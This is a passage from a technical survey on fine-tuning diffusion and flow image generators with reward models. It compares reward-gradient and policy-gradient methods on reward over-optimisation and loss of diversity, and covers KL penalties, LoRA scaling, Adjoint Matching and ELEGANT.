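| Text accuracy | No penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 |
| Text accuracy | KL penalty | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 |
| Text accuracy | GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 |
| GenEval | Untuned | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 |
| GenEval | No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 |
| GenEval | KL penalty | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 |
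| GenEval | GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 |

Without a penalty, the model learned both tasks but scored worse than the untuned model on both held-out rewards. Its images were noisy, with blurred backgrounds and ringing near edges. The ordinary penalty prevented this, but after the same number of steps the proxy reward was 14 points lower on GenEval and 7 points lower on text than without a penalty.

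The runs with the ordinary penalty also stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, which accounts for one point of each difference. Without a penalty, this change alone slightly improved the held-out scores. Liu and colleagues reached 95% on GenEval with a penalty, so a penalty may delay the gain more than it limits it.

GARDO applies the penalty only where the proxy looks unreliable. It calculates each image's uncertainty as the proportion of the batch that the image beats on the proxy reward, minus the average of the same proportions for two other scores, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. Suppose an image beats 95% of its batch on text accuracy but only 20% and 30% on the other two scores. Its uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. An image that beats 95%, 90% and 80% has an uncertainty of only 0.10. GARDO penalizes about 10% of the images, choosing those with the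 highest uncertainty.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current one whenever the divergence exceeds a threshold, or after a set number of updates. This stops the penalty from holding back a model that has improved, but the penalty then no longer limits the total distance from the pretrained model. GARDO nearly matched the proxy rewards of unpenalised training and avoided most of the decline in held-out scores, although HPSv3 still fell from 9.70 to 9.27 on GenEval. The gate does not use PickScore or HPSv3, so they are fairer tests of GARDO than the aesthetic score or ImageReward.

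How exploitation degrades images depends on the type of reward. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that preference rewards often lead to recurring colours, styles and visual templates. Exploitation is typically more severe with rule-based rewards, where backgrounds become simple or disappear. An object detector does not score scenery, so nothing in the reward preserves it.

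Adding a preference score to GenEval restored richer scenes in that work. He and colleagues had less success with a mixture of 80% text accuracy, 10% aesthetic score and 10% ImageReward, which considerably slowed learning of the text task.

These flaws are broad, which may explain why policy gradients exploit them so easily. Samples from the same prompt already differ in colour and in how much background they contain, so comparing their scores shows which choice does better. The factor of √d matters much more for a fine pattern that needs thousands of coordinates to line up. Reward gradients should therefore have a much larger advantage in exploiting fine patterns than in exploiting broad preferences or omissions. The noise in the GRPO images does not contradict this, because the text reward does not penalise noise, so the noise may be a side effect of training rather than something that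 raised the score.

### Comparing methods at equal divergence

Research on language models shows how to measure exploitation over a whole training run, and why the choice of measure matters. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human labels by treating the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true ("gold") reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy reward models on them. They then optimised against each proxy, either with PPO or by drawing n answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest (best-of-n), and tracked the gold reward.

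The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. Let D be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and let c₁ and c₂ be constants fitted separately for each method. The curves were

- **best-of-n:** gold reward = D · (c₁ − c₂ · D)
- **PPO:** gold reward = D · (c₁ − c₂ · log D)

The first curve peaks at D = c₁/(2c₂) and the second at D = exp(c₁/c₂ − 1). Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. Using larger proxy models or training them on more data raised the peak.

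*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the PPO formula also fits methods that train directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. Over-optimisation is therefore not specific to one algorithm.

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both in improving the gold reward and in over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing optimisers, because some changes to a model increase it without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter the model's behaviour substantially. When they plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak gold reward. This fits the objection that different optimisers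 exploit a reward to a similar degree once they reach the same score.

The linear example shows that the same problem would affect a comparison of reward backpropagation and policy gradients. After N small updates, each from one sample, random drift makes the policy gradient's squared distance from the start, and with it the KL divergence, 1 + (d + 1)/N times that of reward backpropagation. At N = d + 1, its divergence is therefore twice as large for the same reward. At equal divergence, reward backpropagation would have the higher proxy reward and could appear to exploit the reward model more, even if both methods exploit it equally at any given proxy reward.

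### Comparing methods at equal reward

In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare seven methods at nearly the same proxy reward. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each method until its aesthetic score rose from 5.51 to about 6.0, then measured 12 other properties. Every method lowered the HPSv2 score, from 0.280 to between 0.261 and 0.279. PickScore ranged from 20.99 for DDPO to 21.56 for their own method, compared with 21.29 before tuning. Methods can therefore exploit the reward model to considerably different degrees at a similar proxy reward, even when none of them uses reward gradients.

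The final aesthetic scores match only loosely, ranging from 5.96 to 6.07, and the largest gain was about a quarter larger than the smallest. The method with the largest gain, TDPO, also had the lowest HPSv2 score. None of the seven methods uses reward backpropagation, so the comparison cannot show whether it makes exploitation worse.

The human evaluation by Shen and colleagues comes closer, although they did not design it for this purpose. They tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with two reward-gradient methods, ReFL and DRaFT-LV, and one policy-gradient method, DanceGRPO. All three finished with almost the same proxy reward.

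| Model | HPSv2.1 (proxy) | PickScore | ImageReward | Rated excellent overall | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 5.3% | – |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 3.1% | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 4.7% | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 3.7% | 480 |

People gave fewer excellent ratings to all three tuned models than to the untuned one, though the drop for DRaFT-LV was small. DanceGRPO's ratings fell between those of the two reward-gradient methods, so there is no sign that using gradients caused more exploitation at the same reward score. DanceGRPO also used 20 to 30 times as many GPU hours as those methods. Both results fit the view that reward-gradient methods develop the same problems sooner.

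PickScore and ImageReward rose for all three models, so neither held-out reward reflected the decline in human ratings. Rising held-out scores therefore do not rule out exploitation.

The comparison covers only a reward gain of less than 0.01. Wang and colleagues raised HPSv2.1 by about 0.1 on the same base model with reward gradients, and the two families might differ more after a gain that large. Shen and colleagues used their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT-LV, and they did not match the models on KL divergence from the pretrained model. A direct test would tune one model on one reward with both families, save checkpoints across a wide range of scores, and have people rate checkpoints with equal proxy reward. Repeating the test with and without noise at the last step would separate the effect of the estimator from that of the sampler.

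## Loss of coverage

Fine-tuning can narrow what a generator produces even when the reward model has no flaws. Suppose people rate good pictures of terriers at 9.01 and good pictures of every other breed at 9.00, and the reward model reproduces these ratings exactly. Under the plain objective, the best response to the prompt "a dog" is then a terrier every time. The generator isn't exploiting the reward model, since the scores are all accurate, but it no longer produces the poodles and spaniels that the pretrained model did.

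Coverage is how much of the pretrained model's range of good outputs the tuned model still produces. Detecting a loss of coverage requires comparing many images, whereas exploitation is often visible in a single one. A better reward can reduce exploitation without restoring variety. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) includes models tuned with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method, either on GenEval alone or on GenEval together with PickScore and related preference rewards. Adding the preference rewards raised preference scores well above those of every other method in the comparison, but two measures of diversity were lower, at 0.102 and 0.106, compared with 0.109 and 0.143 for GenEval alone.

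With a KL penalty, the optimum is the tilted distribution, which keeps every breed but favours terriers more strongly as α falls. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that if exactly one image has the highest reward, the optimum concentrates entirely on that image as α approaches zero.

### Measuring coverage

Nobody can list all the good outputs of a model, so researchers generate a set of images and measure how varied they are. The most common measure is the average distance between pairs of images for the same prompt. LPIPS compares two images by how a pretrained vision network responds to each patch. DreamSim further trains three pretrained networks on human judgements of similarity and combines their outputs into one vector per image. Liu and colleagues generate 40 images for each of 40 prompts and average the squared DreamSim distance over each prompt's 780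 pairs.

The average distance between images does not measure how many kinds of image a model produces. If a model produces only two images, each half of the time, and their squared distance is 1, the average over all pairs is about 0.5. A model that produces 40 different images, each at a squared distance of 0.5 from every other, gets nearly the same score. Noise and visual defects can also increase the distance without adding anything useful.

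Recall is the share of the pretrained model's images that the tuned model covers. An image counts as covered if, in a feature space, it falls inside a sphere centred on at least one of the tuned model's images. Each sphere is just large enough to reach the tenth-nearest neighbour of its central image among the tuned model's images. Recall does not measure frequency, so a kind of image that drops from half of the output to a fiftieth may still count as fully covered. The pretrained model's poor images also count as much as its good ones, so recall falls even if tuning removes only the poor ones.

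The Vendi score estimates the number of distinct images in a set from their similarities. It is 1 if all the images are identical, and 4 if they form four equal groups with identical images within each group and nothing in common between groups. The score does not compare the images with those from the pretrained model, so it can rise while new kinds of image replace the old ones.

DreamSim diversity and recall can move in opposite directions. In tests by Liu and colleagues, CADS, a method that perturbs the prompt information during sampling, raised the DreamSim diversity of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.748 to 0.781, while recall fell from 1.000 to 0.661. Some of that fall may be an artefact, because a recall of exactly 1 for the untuned model suggests that its images were compared with themselves. A fresh set from the same model would probably score lower.

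### A sampler with two modes

The plain objective favours narrow output whichever estimator one uses, but the two estimators may narrow it at different speeds. A toy sampler with two modes, or clusters of similar outputs, helps to separate the effect of the estimator from that of the objective:

x = tanh(k(z − θ)), with z drawn from a standard Gaussian, and r(x) = (1 + x)/2.

Here θ is a single number that starts at 0, and k controls how sharply the sampler separates the modes. At k = 100, nearly every z above θ gives an x close to 1 and a reward close to 1, while nearly every z below θ gives an x close to −1 and a reward close to 0. Each mode therefore receives half the samples at first, and lowering θ moves probability into the higher-reward mode.

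For large k, the expected reward is the probability that z exceeds θ, so its derivative at θ = 0 is −0.40, minus the height of the Gaussian density at its centre. Both estimators have this average:

- **Pathwise:** the estimate from one sample is −(k/2) · (1 − x²).
- **Policy gradient:** z − θ is a Gaussian variable with mean −θ, so with a baseline of 1/2 the estimate is −(r − 1/2) · z, which is close to −|z|/2.

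The mean square of the pathwise estimate is about 0.40 · k/3, or 13.3 at k = 100, so its standard deviation is about 3.6. The standard deviation of the policy gradient estimate is about 0.30. At k = 100, the pathwise estimator therefore needs about 145 times as many samples as the policy gradient for the same precision, and this factor grows in proportion to k.

This is because x hardly changes with θ except near the boundary between the modes. About 96% of the pathwise signal comes from values of z within 0.02 of the boundary, which make up 1.6% of all samples, and 77% of batches of 16 contain none of them. In an image model, the samples near the boundary would be the rare pictures halfway between a terrier and a poodle. The policy gradient uses every sample, because each one falls in one mode or the other and its reward shows which.

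Gradient clipping can remove much of the remaining gradient signal. Clipping each single-sample estimate to a length of 1 reduces the size of the average pathwise estimate from 0.40 to about 0.025, because the few informative samples are the ones with long gradients. Truncation may have a similar effect, since high-noise steps largely determine what an image shows and a truncated gradient omits their terms.

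Policy gradients can therefore outperform reward backpropagation at moving probability between modes. But the toy example has only one noise coordinate, so it doesn't show their main weakness. Suppose the sampler has d coordinates and only the first decides the mode. Each irrelevant coordinate then adds a variance of about 0.25 to the policy-gradient estimate, whereas the pathwise estimate for those coordinates is zero. At k = 100, the policy gradient has lower total variance than the pathwise estimate only up to about 53 coordinates. For the 16,384 coordinates of Stable Diffusion's array, k would have to exceed about 30,000 for the policy gradient to have lower variance, unless the weights can move the samples in only a few directions.

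A more precise gradient estimate also does not guarantee better coverage. Under the plain objective, it makes training empty the worse mode sooner. With a KL penalty of α = 1, the tilted distribution has 27% of its samples in the worse mode, and a precise estimate helps training stop near that share.

A model can also lose coverage within a mode, which the toy example does not show because its reward is flat there. A real reward usually varies within a mode, and its gradient moves every image toward higher reward. The images can then converge on the same look without any of them crossing to another mode. Pathwise gradients are well suited to this kind of movement, so a method that is slow to empty a mode may still quickly make the images within it look alike.

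Neither estimator can find a mode that the model never samples. At θ = 4, about one sample in 32,000 reaches the better mode, so a batch of 1,000 contains no such sample 97% of the time. Nearly all the rewards and their slopes are then zero. With the average reward as the baseline, both estimates are practically zero even though lowering θ would help.

The same problem affects modes that tuning has removed. Liu and colleagues point out that a KL penalty computed on the model's own samples gives no signal from outputs that the model no longer produces. The penalty for removing them is also small. A model that keeps a fraction m of the pretrained distribution, in its original proportions, has a KL divergence of log(1/m) from that distribution. This is 0.69 after losing half of the distribution and only 4.6 after losing 99% of it.

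### Collapse with reward gradients

The most extreme case is the collapse that led Prabhudesai and colleagues to randomise the number of backpropagated steps in AlignProp. With full backpropagation, their model produced the same image for every prompt after only two epochs of training. They used human evaluations of the images to choose the range for the number of steps, so the effect of randomisation on diversity is harder to judge.

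The plain objective could explain this collapse for some rewards but probably not for others. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so generating one image for every prompt can be optimal. That image would usually score badly on HPSv2, so unstable gradients would be a more likely cause of collapse with that reward. When Clark and colleagues backpropagated through all 50 steps on HPSv2, the score on test prompts still rose. This would be unlikely if the model had generated the same image for every prompt, so full backpropagation does not always cause such a rapid collapse.

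Their models did collapse on the aesthetic reward, however, and dropout in the reward model did not prevent it. They also added a term to the reward that favoured dissimilar images within a batch. To save computation, they compared each batch only with itself in reverse order, which covers two of the six pairs in a batch of four. They measured dissimilarity with both Euclidean distance and LPIPS, and neither was satisfactory. With a large weight on LPIPS, the images in a batch differed more, but they scored lower on the aesthetic predictor and became overly stylised.

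The pairing may explain part of this failure. If a program draws prompts at random from a list of 45 animals, about 44 of every 45 pairs show two different animals. The model can then increase the dissimilarity by making its cats look less like its horses, while still drawing the same cat every time. A term that compared several images generated from the same prompt would measure the missing variety more directly.

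*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) also finds low diversity with DRaFT. The paper's alternative, annealed importance guidance, acts during image generation and produced much more varied images than DRaFT across several architectures and rewards.

In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025), Kang, Lee and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic predictor and on HPSv2 with three random seeds, and tracked diversity with LPIPS and DreamSim as the reward rose. ReFL and DRaFT reached high aesthetic scores, but diversity and agreement with the prompt fell sharply. DDPO did not reach a comparable aesthetic score, so the experiment cannot show how much diversity it would have lost at that level.

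### Collapse with policy gradients

Policy gradients also lose coverage. Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, used DDPO to tune a diffusion model that generates faces without a prompt. They attributed the loss of coverage to the early, high-noise steps. To test this, they started each image with the tuned model and switched to the pretrained one partway through. Most of the change in the final image came from the early steps, and switching halfway through gave nearly the same result as using the tuned model throughout.

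Their method, hierarchical reward fine-tuning (HRF), therefore starts from a finished image, adds noise up to an intermediate level and applies DDPO only to the remaining steps, which preserves much of the composition. HRF takes its starting steps from preset windows. A second version, HRF-D, searches for the step that increases the reward most while changing the images little. The table shows their results with the aesthetic reward, based on 2,142 images per model. The Inception score is an older measure that combines image quality with the variety of classes an image classifier recognises.

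| Measure | Untuned | DDPO | HRF | HRF-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 5.11 | 5.55 | 5.18 | 5.41 |
| Vendi score, CLIP features | 10.34 | 4.55 | 9.89 | 9.59 |
| Inception score | 2.07 | 1.58 | 2.04 | 1.91 |

DDPO cut the effective number of distinct faces by more than half while gaining 0.44 points. HRF kept nearly all of them but gained only a sixth as much, so it may have preserved diversity mainly by changing the model very little. HRF-D is better evidence because it kept 93% of the Vendi score and achieved about two thirds of DDPO's gain. However, its learning rate was 30 times DDPO's and its batches were larger, so the choice of steps was not the only difference.

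Diversity did not fall with every reward. When Barceló and colleagues rewarded small JPEG files, DDPO raised the Vendi score from 10.34 to 13.04. They do not count this as a success because some of the added variety may lie outside the original model's range.

ReFL computes gradients only at late, low-noise steps and still lost diversity sharply, so high-noise steps cannot be the whole explanation. Because all steps share the same weights, those updates probably affect the earlier steps too, as other changes do.

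Text-to-image models also lose coverage when tuned with recent policy-gradient methods. Liu and colleagues compared several of these methods with their own method, DRIFT, by tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Nabla-GFlowNet is the only tuning method in the table that uses reward gradients.

| Method | Reward | DreamSim diversity | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
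| Untuned | 0.265 | 0.748 | 1.000 | 79.0 |
| DDPO | 0.585 | 0.397 | 0.223 | 39.2 |
| GRPO | 0.593 | 0.380 | 0.199 | 36.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.550 | 0.415 | 0.295 | 43.7 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.557 | 0.419 | 0.296 | 44.2 |
| GARDO | 0.618 | 0.457 | 0.267 | 42.1 |
| DRIFT | 0.919 | 0.570 | 0.297 | 44.9 |

DDPO and GRPO reduced the model's diversity by about half, as measured by DreamSim and Vendi. The KL penalty recovered only a small part of the lost diversity, and the reward was slightly lower.

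DRIFT adds three changes to GRPO:

1. **Selection.** The model generates twice as many images per prompt as the update needs, and the program keeps a closely grouped half. This removes images with unusual rewards, which would otherwise have a strong influence on the update.
2. **Prompt noise.** The program adds random noise to the numerical representation of the prompt, with more noise at the early steps. Adding it during training improved diversity, but adding it only when generating the final images did not.
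3. **A diversity bonus.** Each image earns a bonus for its average DreamSim distance from the rest of its group. The program caps the bonus so that noisy images cannot earn too much, and normalises it separately from the main reward.

Liu and colleagues offer a proof that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, based on a known result about bonuses that equal the change in some quantity from one step to the next. In a finite chain, that result requires the quantity to end at a fixed value, but here the diversity of the finished image remains in the total. Suppose two images have rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, a squared distance of 1, and a bonus weight of 0.1. Always producing the first image earns 1.00, while an even mixture earns about 0.995 + 0.05 = 1.045. The bonus therefore seems to work because it changes the optimum, which is desirable if the original optimum is a single image.

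DRIFT's advantage also depends on the measure. Its DreamSim score is much higher than that of GRPO with a KL penalty, but DRIFT trains on DreamSim. Its Vendi score is only slightly higher, and recall is practically the same for both methods, though DRIFT kept that level of recall at a far higher reward. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DRIFT had the highest reward and the highest score on all three measures among the tuned models. Its recall was still only 0.172, so its output also lacked most of the original range.

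### Comparing the speed of collapse

Reward backpropagation very probably loses coverage faster than policy gradients, both per update and per query. AlignProp's two epochs are an extreme example. This happens because reward gradients raise the reward with far fewer queries, and the plain objective favours narrower output as the reward rises. After the same number of queries, backpropagation should therefore give a higher reward but less variety.

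The evidence does not show a consistent difference between reward-gradient and policy-gradient methods in how much coverage they lose per unit of reward. The closest comparison is Liu and colleagues' test of Nabla-GFlowNet against GRPO with a KL penalty. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the two methods reached nearly the same reward with both PickScore and HPSv2. DreamSim diversity was 0.419 for Nabla-GFlowNet and 0.415 for GRPO with PickScore, and 0.457 and 0.434 with HPSv2. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Nabla-GFlowNet had slightly lower reward and diversity with both reward models. In these experiments, using reward gradients did not in itself reduce coverage much.

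This comparison does not settle the question for DRaFT or AlignProp, because Nabla-GFlowNet and the penalised GRPO are both designed to keep the model close to the pretrained one, and plain backpropagation is not. Kang and colleagues' experiment does include plain backpropagation, but DDPO's aesthetic score stayed too low to compare it with DRaFT and ReFL at the high rewards where those two had collapsed.

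*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* uses a more suitable design, measuring each model at the first checkpoint that reaches a set reward. Applying this design to DRaFT and a recent policy-gradient method, both without a penalty, would show whether backpropagation loses more variety for the same gain in reward or only loses it sooner.

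## Using reward gradients while staying close to the pretrained model

Reward backpropagation raises the reward so quickly that a developer can trade some of the gain for better images and more variety. The simplest methods constrain an ordinary training run. More elaborate methods change the training objective so that its optimum is the tilted distribution rather than a few high-scoring images.

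### Stopping early, penalising or scaling down

Clark and colleagues compared three ways to keep models tuned with DRaFT-LV close to the pretrained model. They trained on HPSv2 and used PickScore as the held-out reward. Early stopping takes a checkpoint from partway through the run. A KL penalty adds the squared difference between the tuned and pretrained noise predictions to the loss. LoRA scaling, which worked best, multiplies the trained LoRA weights by a number below 1.

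Scaling requires no retraining because LoRA keeps the changes from fine-tuning in separate matrices, whose product a developer can multiply by any factor λ between 0 (the pretrained model) and 1 (the tuned one). One training run therefore provides a continuous range of models, and choosing among them takes only a few test images at each λ. Early stopping also needs just one run but offers only the saved checkpoints. A KL penalty acts during training, so Clark and colleagues had to train a separate model for each penalty strength. They set λ to 0.75 for a model tuned on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score.

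The KL penalty was weak because it covered only the last denoising step, so the high-noise steps could drift without being directly penalized. PickScore also doesn't measure variety, so the experiment cannot show which restraint best preserves coverage.

A limitation of scaling is that it shrinks useful and harmful changes by the same factor. Suppose a sample has two coordinates, a and b, each equal to a weight times Gaussian noise, and both weights start at 1. The reward is −(100a² + b²)/2, so a affects it far more than b does. Long training drives both weights to zero, which makes every sample identical. Scaling these changes by λ = 0.5 brings both standard deviations back to 0.5. The tilted distribution at α = 1 has standard deviations of 0.10 for a and 0.71 for b, so it keeps most of the variety in b, which hardly affects the reward.

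### A Gaussian example

The simplest case of tilting has one coordinate. Let the pretrained distribution be N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the reward be x itself. The tilted density is proportional to

exp(−x²/2) · exp(x/α) = exp(−(x − 1/α)²/2) · exp(1/(2α²)).

The last factor is a constant, so the tilted distribution is N(1/α, 1). Tilting moves the mean by 1/α and leaves the spread alone.

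If the sampler is x = θ + ε, the expected reward is θ and its gradient is 1 everywhere, so training without the penalty increases θ for as long as it runs. The KL divergence of N(θ, 1) from N(0, 1) is θ²/2, so the penalised objective is θ − αθ²/2, with gradient 1 − αθ. Training with the penalty therefore slows down as θ grows and stops at θ = 1/α. With α = 0.5 it stops at 2, around which the pretrained model occasionally produces samples, but with α = 0.1 it stops at 10, which the pretrained model would practically never produce.

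### Fine-tuning as a control problem

A real sampler has many steps, and the penalty has to apply to all of them. Stochastic control, the theory of steering a random process at the lowest cost, provides a way to set this up. Let t run from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished sample) in steps of length h. Fine-tuning adds a push, called the control u, to each step of the pretrained sampler:

x(t−h) = pretrained step + h · σ(t) · u(x(t), t).

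The objective is the expected reward minus a charge for pushing:

E[ r(x(0)) ] − α · E[ Σ_t h · |u(x(t), t)|²/2 ].

The penalty on the control u is equivalent to the KL penalty. At each step, the control moves the mean by hσ(t)u, and the noise has standard deviation σ(t)√h, so the KL divergence for one step is h|u|²/2. The ideal control is σ(t) · ∇v/α, where v is the value function, and it produces the same shift as the ideal denoising step derived earlier.

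The control formulation also inherits the bias from the fixed starting noise, and the Gaussian example shows how large it can be. Suppose the start z and the finished sample x are both N(0, 1) with correlation ρ. Given z, the finished sample has mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². The control can tilt only this remaining randomness, so the finished samples follow

N((1 − ρ²)/α, 1)

instead of N(1/α, 1). At ρ = 0.9 the mean moves by only 19% of the correct amount, and at ρ = 1, a deterministic sampler, it does not move at all. A smaller α would make up the difference here. In general it would not, because some starts leave more room for improvement than others.

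### Adjoint Matching

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call the noise schedule that removes this bias memoryless, because it makes the finished sample independent of the start. For a flow model trained on straight lines between noise and data, the schedule is

σ(t) = √(2t/(1 − t)).

The memoryless schedule adds very large noise near the start of sampling, which removes the sample's dependence on its starting point, and the added noise falls to zero at the finished sample. Flow-GRPO's formula gives the same schedule at a = √2, but its usual setting, a = 0.7, injects about a quarter of that variance. For a diffusion model, the memoryless schedule matches the stochastic sampler of the first diffusion models in the limit of many small steps. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that fine-tuning must use this schedule if the user wants to switch to another sampler afterwards, including a deterministic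 one, and still draw from the tilted distribution.

Their method, Adjoint Matching, then trains the model by regression. For a flow model with velocity v_θ, one round has three steps:

1. **Sample.** The program generates images with the memoryless schedule and stores every partly noised sample, but no activations. Each step is x(t−h) = x(t) − h · (2v_θ + x(t)/(1 − t)) + σ(t) · √h · ε. A small offset in the schedule avoids dividing by zero at t = 1.
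2. **Carry the reward gradient back.** The program starts from a(0) = ∇r(x(0))/α and computes a(t) = a(t−h) · M_pre(t), where M_pre(t) is the Jacobian of the pretrained model's step at the stored sample. The vector a(t) is called the adjoint. It estimates how a small change in x(t) would affect the reward.
3. **Regress.** At each stored sample, the target for the tuned velocity is v_pre(x(t)) − (t/(1 − t)) · a(t). The loss is the squared distance between v_θ and this target, weighted by 2(1 − t)/t and summed over the steps. The program treats the samples and the adjoints as constants.

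In the Gaussian example, the adjoint is (1 − t)/(α · ((1 − t)² + t²)) on every path. Halfway through the chain, it equals 1/α, so the target velocity there is the pretrained velocity minus 1/α. This is exactly the velocity that leads to N(1/α, 1). A single path is enough because the reward is linear. With a curved reward, paths that pass through the same point can have different adjoints, and the regression averages them.

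Using only pretrained Jacobians in the second step is a deliberate simplification. The full adjoint would use the current model's Jacobians and add a term for how a change in x(t) alters later control penalties. Regressing on it would give the same gradient as backpropagating the penalised objective through the whole sampler. At the optimum, however, the extra terms average to zero, so Domingo-Enrich and colleagues drop them and call the result the lean adjoint. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) notes that the lean adjoint is generally not the true pathwise gradient, although it preserves the optimum. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that, with the lean adjoint, the ideal control is the only stationary point of the expected loss. The simplification also saves computation and can reduce variance near the end of training.

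The method still multiplies Jacobians along the whole chain, so gradients can explode. But the network that supplies those Jacobians is frozen, so tuning can't make it steeper. The method needs only modest memory because the program handles one network call at a time. It needs more computation than full backpropagation with checkpointing, at seven units per sampling step rather than four, in the units used for sample efficiency. Generation takes one of the seven, the adjoint three and the regression three, assuming every step contributes to the loss.

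### Adjoint Matching against DRaFT and ReFL

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested the method on their own text-to-image flow model with ImageReward as the proxy reward. They gave each method about the same training time and ran it three times, with 40,000 prompts per run. The table shows held-out scores and diversity for images from the deterministic sampler. The HPSv2 and DreamSim scales are larger than those in the earlier tables.

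| Method | ClipScore | PickScore | HPSv2 | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 28.32 | 18.15 | 17.89 | 56.5 |
| ReFL | 30.06 | 19.07 | 23.06 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 30.95 | 19.37 | 24.37 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 | 30.07 | 19.45 | 24.06 | 36.5 |
| Adjoint Matching, 1/α = 1,000 | 31.41 | 19.57 | 23.29 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, 1/α = 2,500 | 31.64 | 19.71 | 24.12 | 39.9 |
| Adjoint Matching, 1/α = 12,500 | 31.65 | 19.76 | 24.49 | 37.2 |

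The most informative comparisons are between rows with similar HPSv2 scores. At a score a little over 23, diversity is 32.7 for ReFL and 43.1 for the most strongly penalised version of Adjoint Matching. At about 24.4, it is 27.4 for DRaFT-1 and 37.2 for the least penalised version of Adjoint Matching. Both gaps are about 10 points, far larger than the standard errors, which are below 2. Adjoint Matching also has the higher ClipScore and PickScore in both pairs. Its advantage over DRaFT-40 is much smaller. At an HPSv2 score of about 24.1, diversity is 39.9 for Adjoint Matching and 36.5 for DRaFT-40, a difference that may be due to chance.

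Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also varied α for Adjoint Matching and the length of training for DRaFT-1. Adjoint Matching gave better combinations of held-out reward and diversity. Varying the training length let DRaFT-1 benefit from early stopping, but the test did not include LoRA scaling, which Clark and colleagues had found more effective.

It is less clear that the penalty preserved the diversity. At 1/α = 12,500, an image whose ImageReward score is 0.01 higher than that of an equally common image becomes about 10⁵⁴ times as likely under the tilted distribution. A penalty this weak would hardly restrain a fully trained model. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also ran two other algorithms with the same objective and α, which ended with diversity of 48.4 and 53.4 and lower held-out scores. All three algorithms have the same optimum but their results differ, so at most one can have reached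 it. The limited training time probably preserved much of the diversity, as early stopping does.

### Changing the starting noise

Another way to remove the bias is to let tuning change the distribution of the starting noise. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposed this a few months before Adjoint Matching. The ideal start distribution is the Gaussian reweighted by exp(v/α), which favours starts that tend to lead to high reward. In the example with correlation ρ, this reweighting moves the mean of the start to ρ/α, which adds ρ²/α to the mean of the finished samples. The control adds the remaining (1 − ρ²)/α, giving the correct total shift of 1/α.

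ELEGANT has three stages. First, it runs the pretrained model many times and fits a network to predict the final reward from the starting noise. It then trains a second diffusion process, with its own KL penalty, to generate starting noise with high predicted reward. Finally, it fine-tunes the main model from that starting noise by backpropagating the reward, minus the control penalty, through the sampler. Generating each new sample requires running both processes.

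In the first stage, Uehara and colleagues recommend regressing on the reward itself, because the value of a start is defined through the average of exp(r/α), and fitting that average is numerically unstable when α is small. This shortcut gives the right answer up to a constant if rewards have the same spread for every start, but it undervalues starts with more variable endings. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that the approach merely moves the difficulty into the starting distribution and requires an extra model. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) makes the theory rigorous and extends it to other divergences.

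One of the experiments with ELEGANT is a rare test in which the true reward is known. The task is to generate eight-letter DNA sequences that bind strongly to a human protein. There are only 65,536 sequences of that length, and laboratory measurements of their binding exist. Uehara and colleagues trained a proxy reward on labelled sequences, tuned a diffusion model on the proxy, and then looked up the true values for the sequences it generated.

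| Method | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, no penalty | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| The same, random truncation as in AlignProp | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| The same, last fifth of the chain only | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.987 | 0.84 |
| ELEGANT | 0.989 | 0.88 |

The untuned model's proxy reward is about 0.45, so even the runs without a penalty probably improved on it. But they missed much of the possible gain, and full backpropagation without a penalty produced the same sequence every time. Neither form of truncation helped much. ELEGANT and PPO finished with almost the same proxy reward, which makes this one of the few comparisons of the two families at equal reward. ELEGANT, which uses reward gradients, had the higher true reward. So reward gradients need not lead to more exploitation when a penalty keeps the model close to its pretrained version, at least on a problem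 this small.

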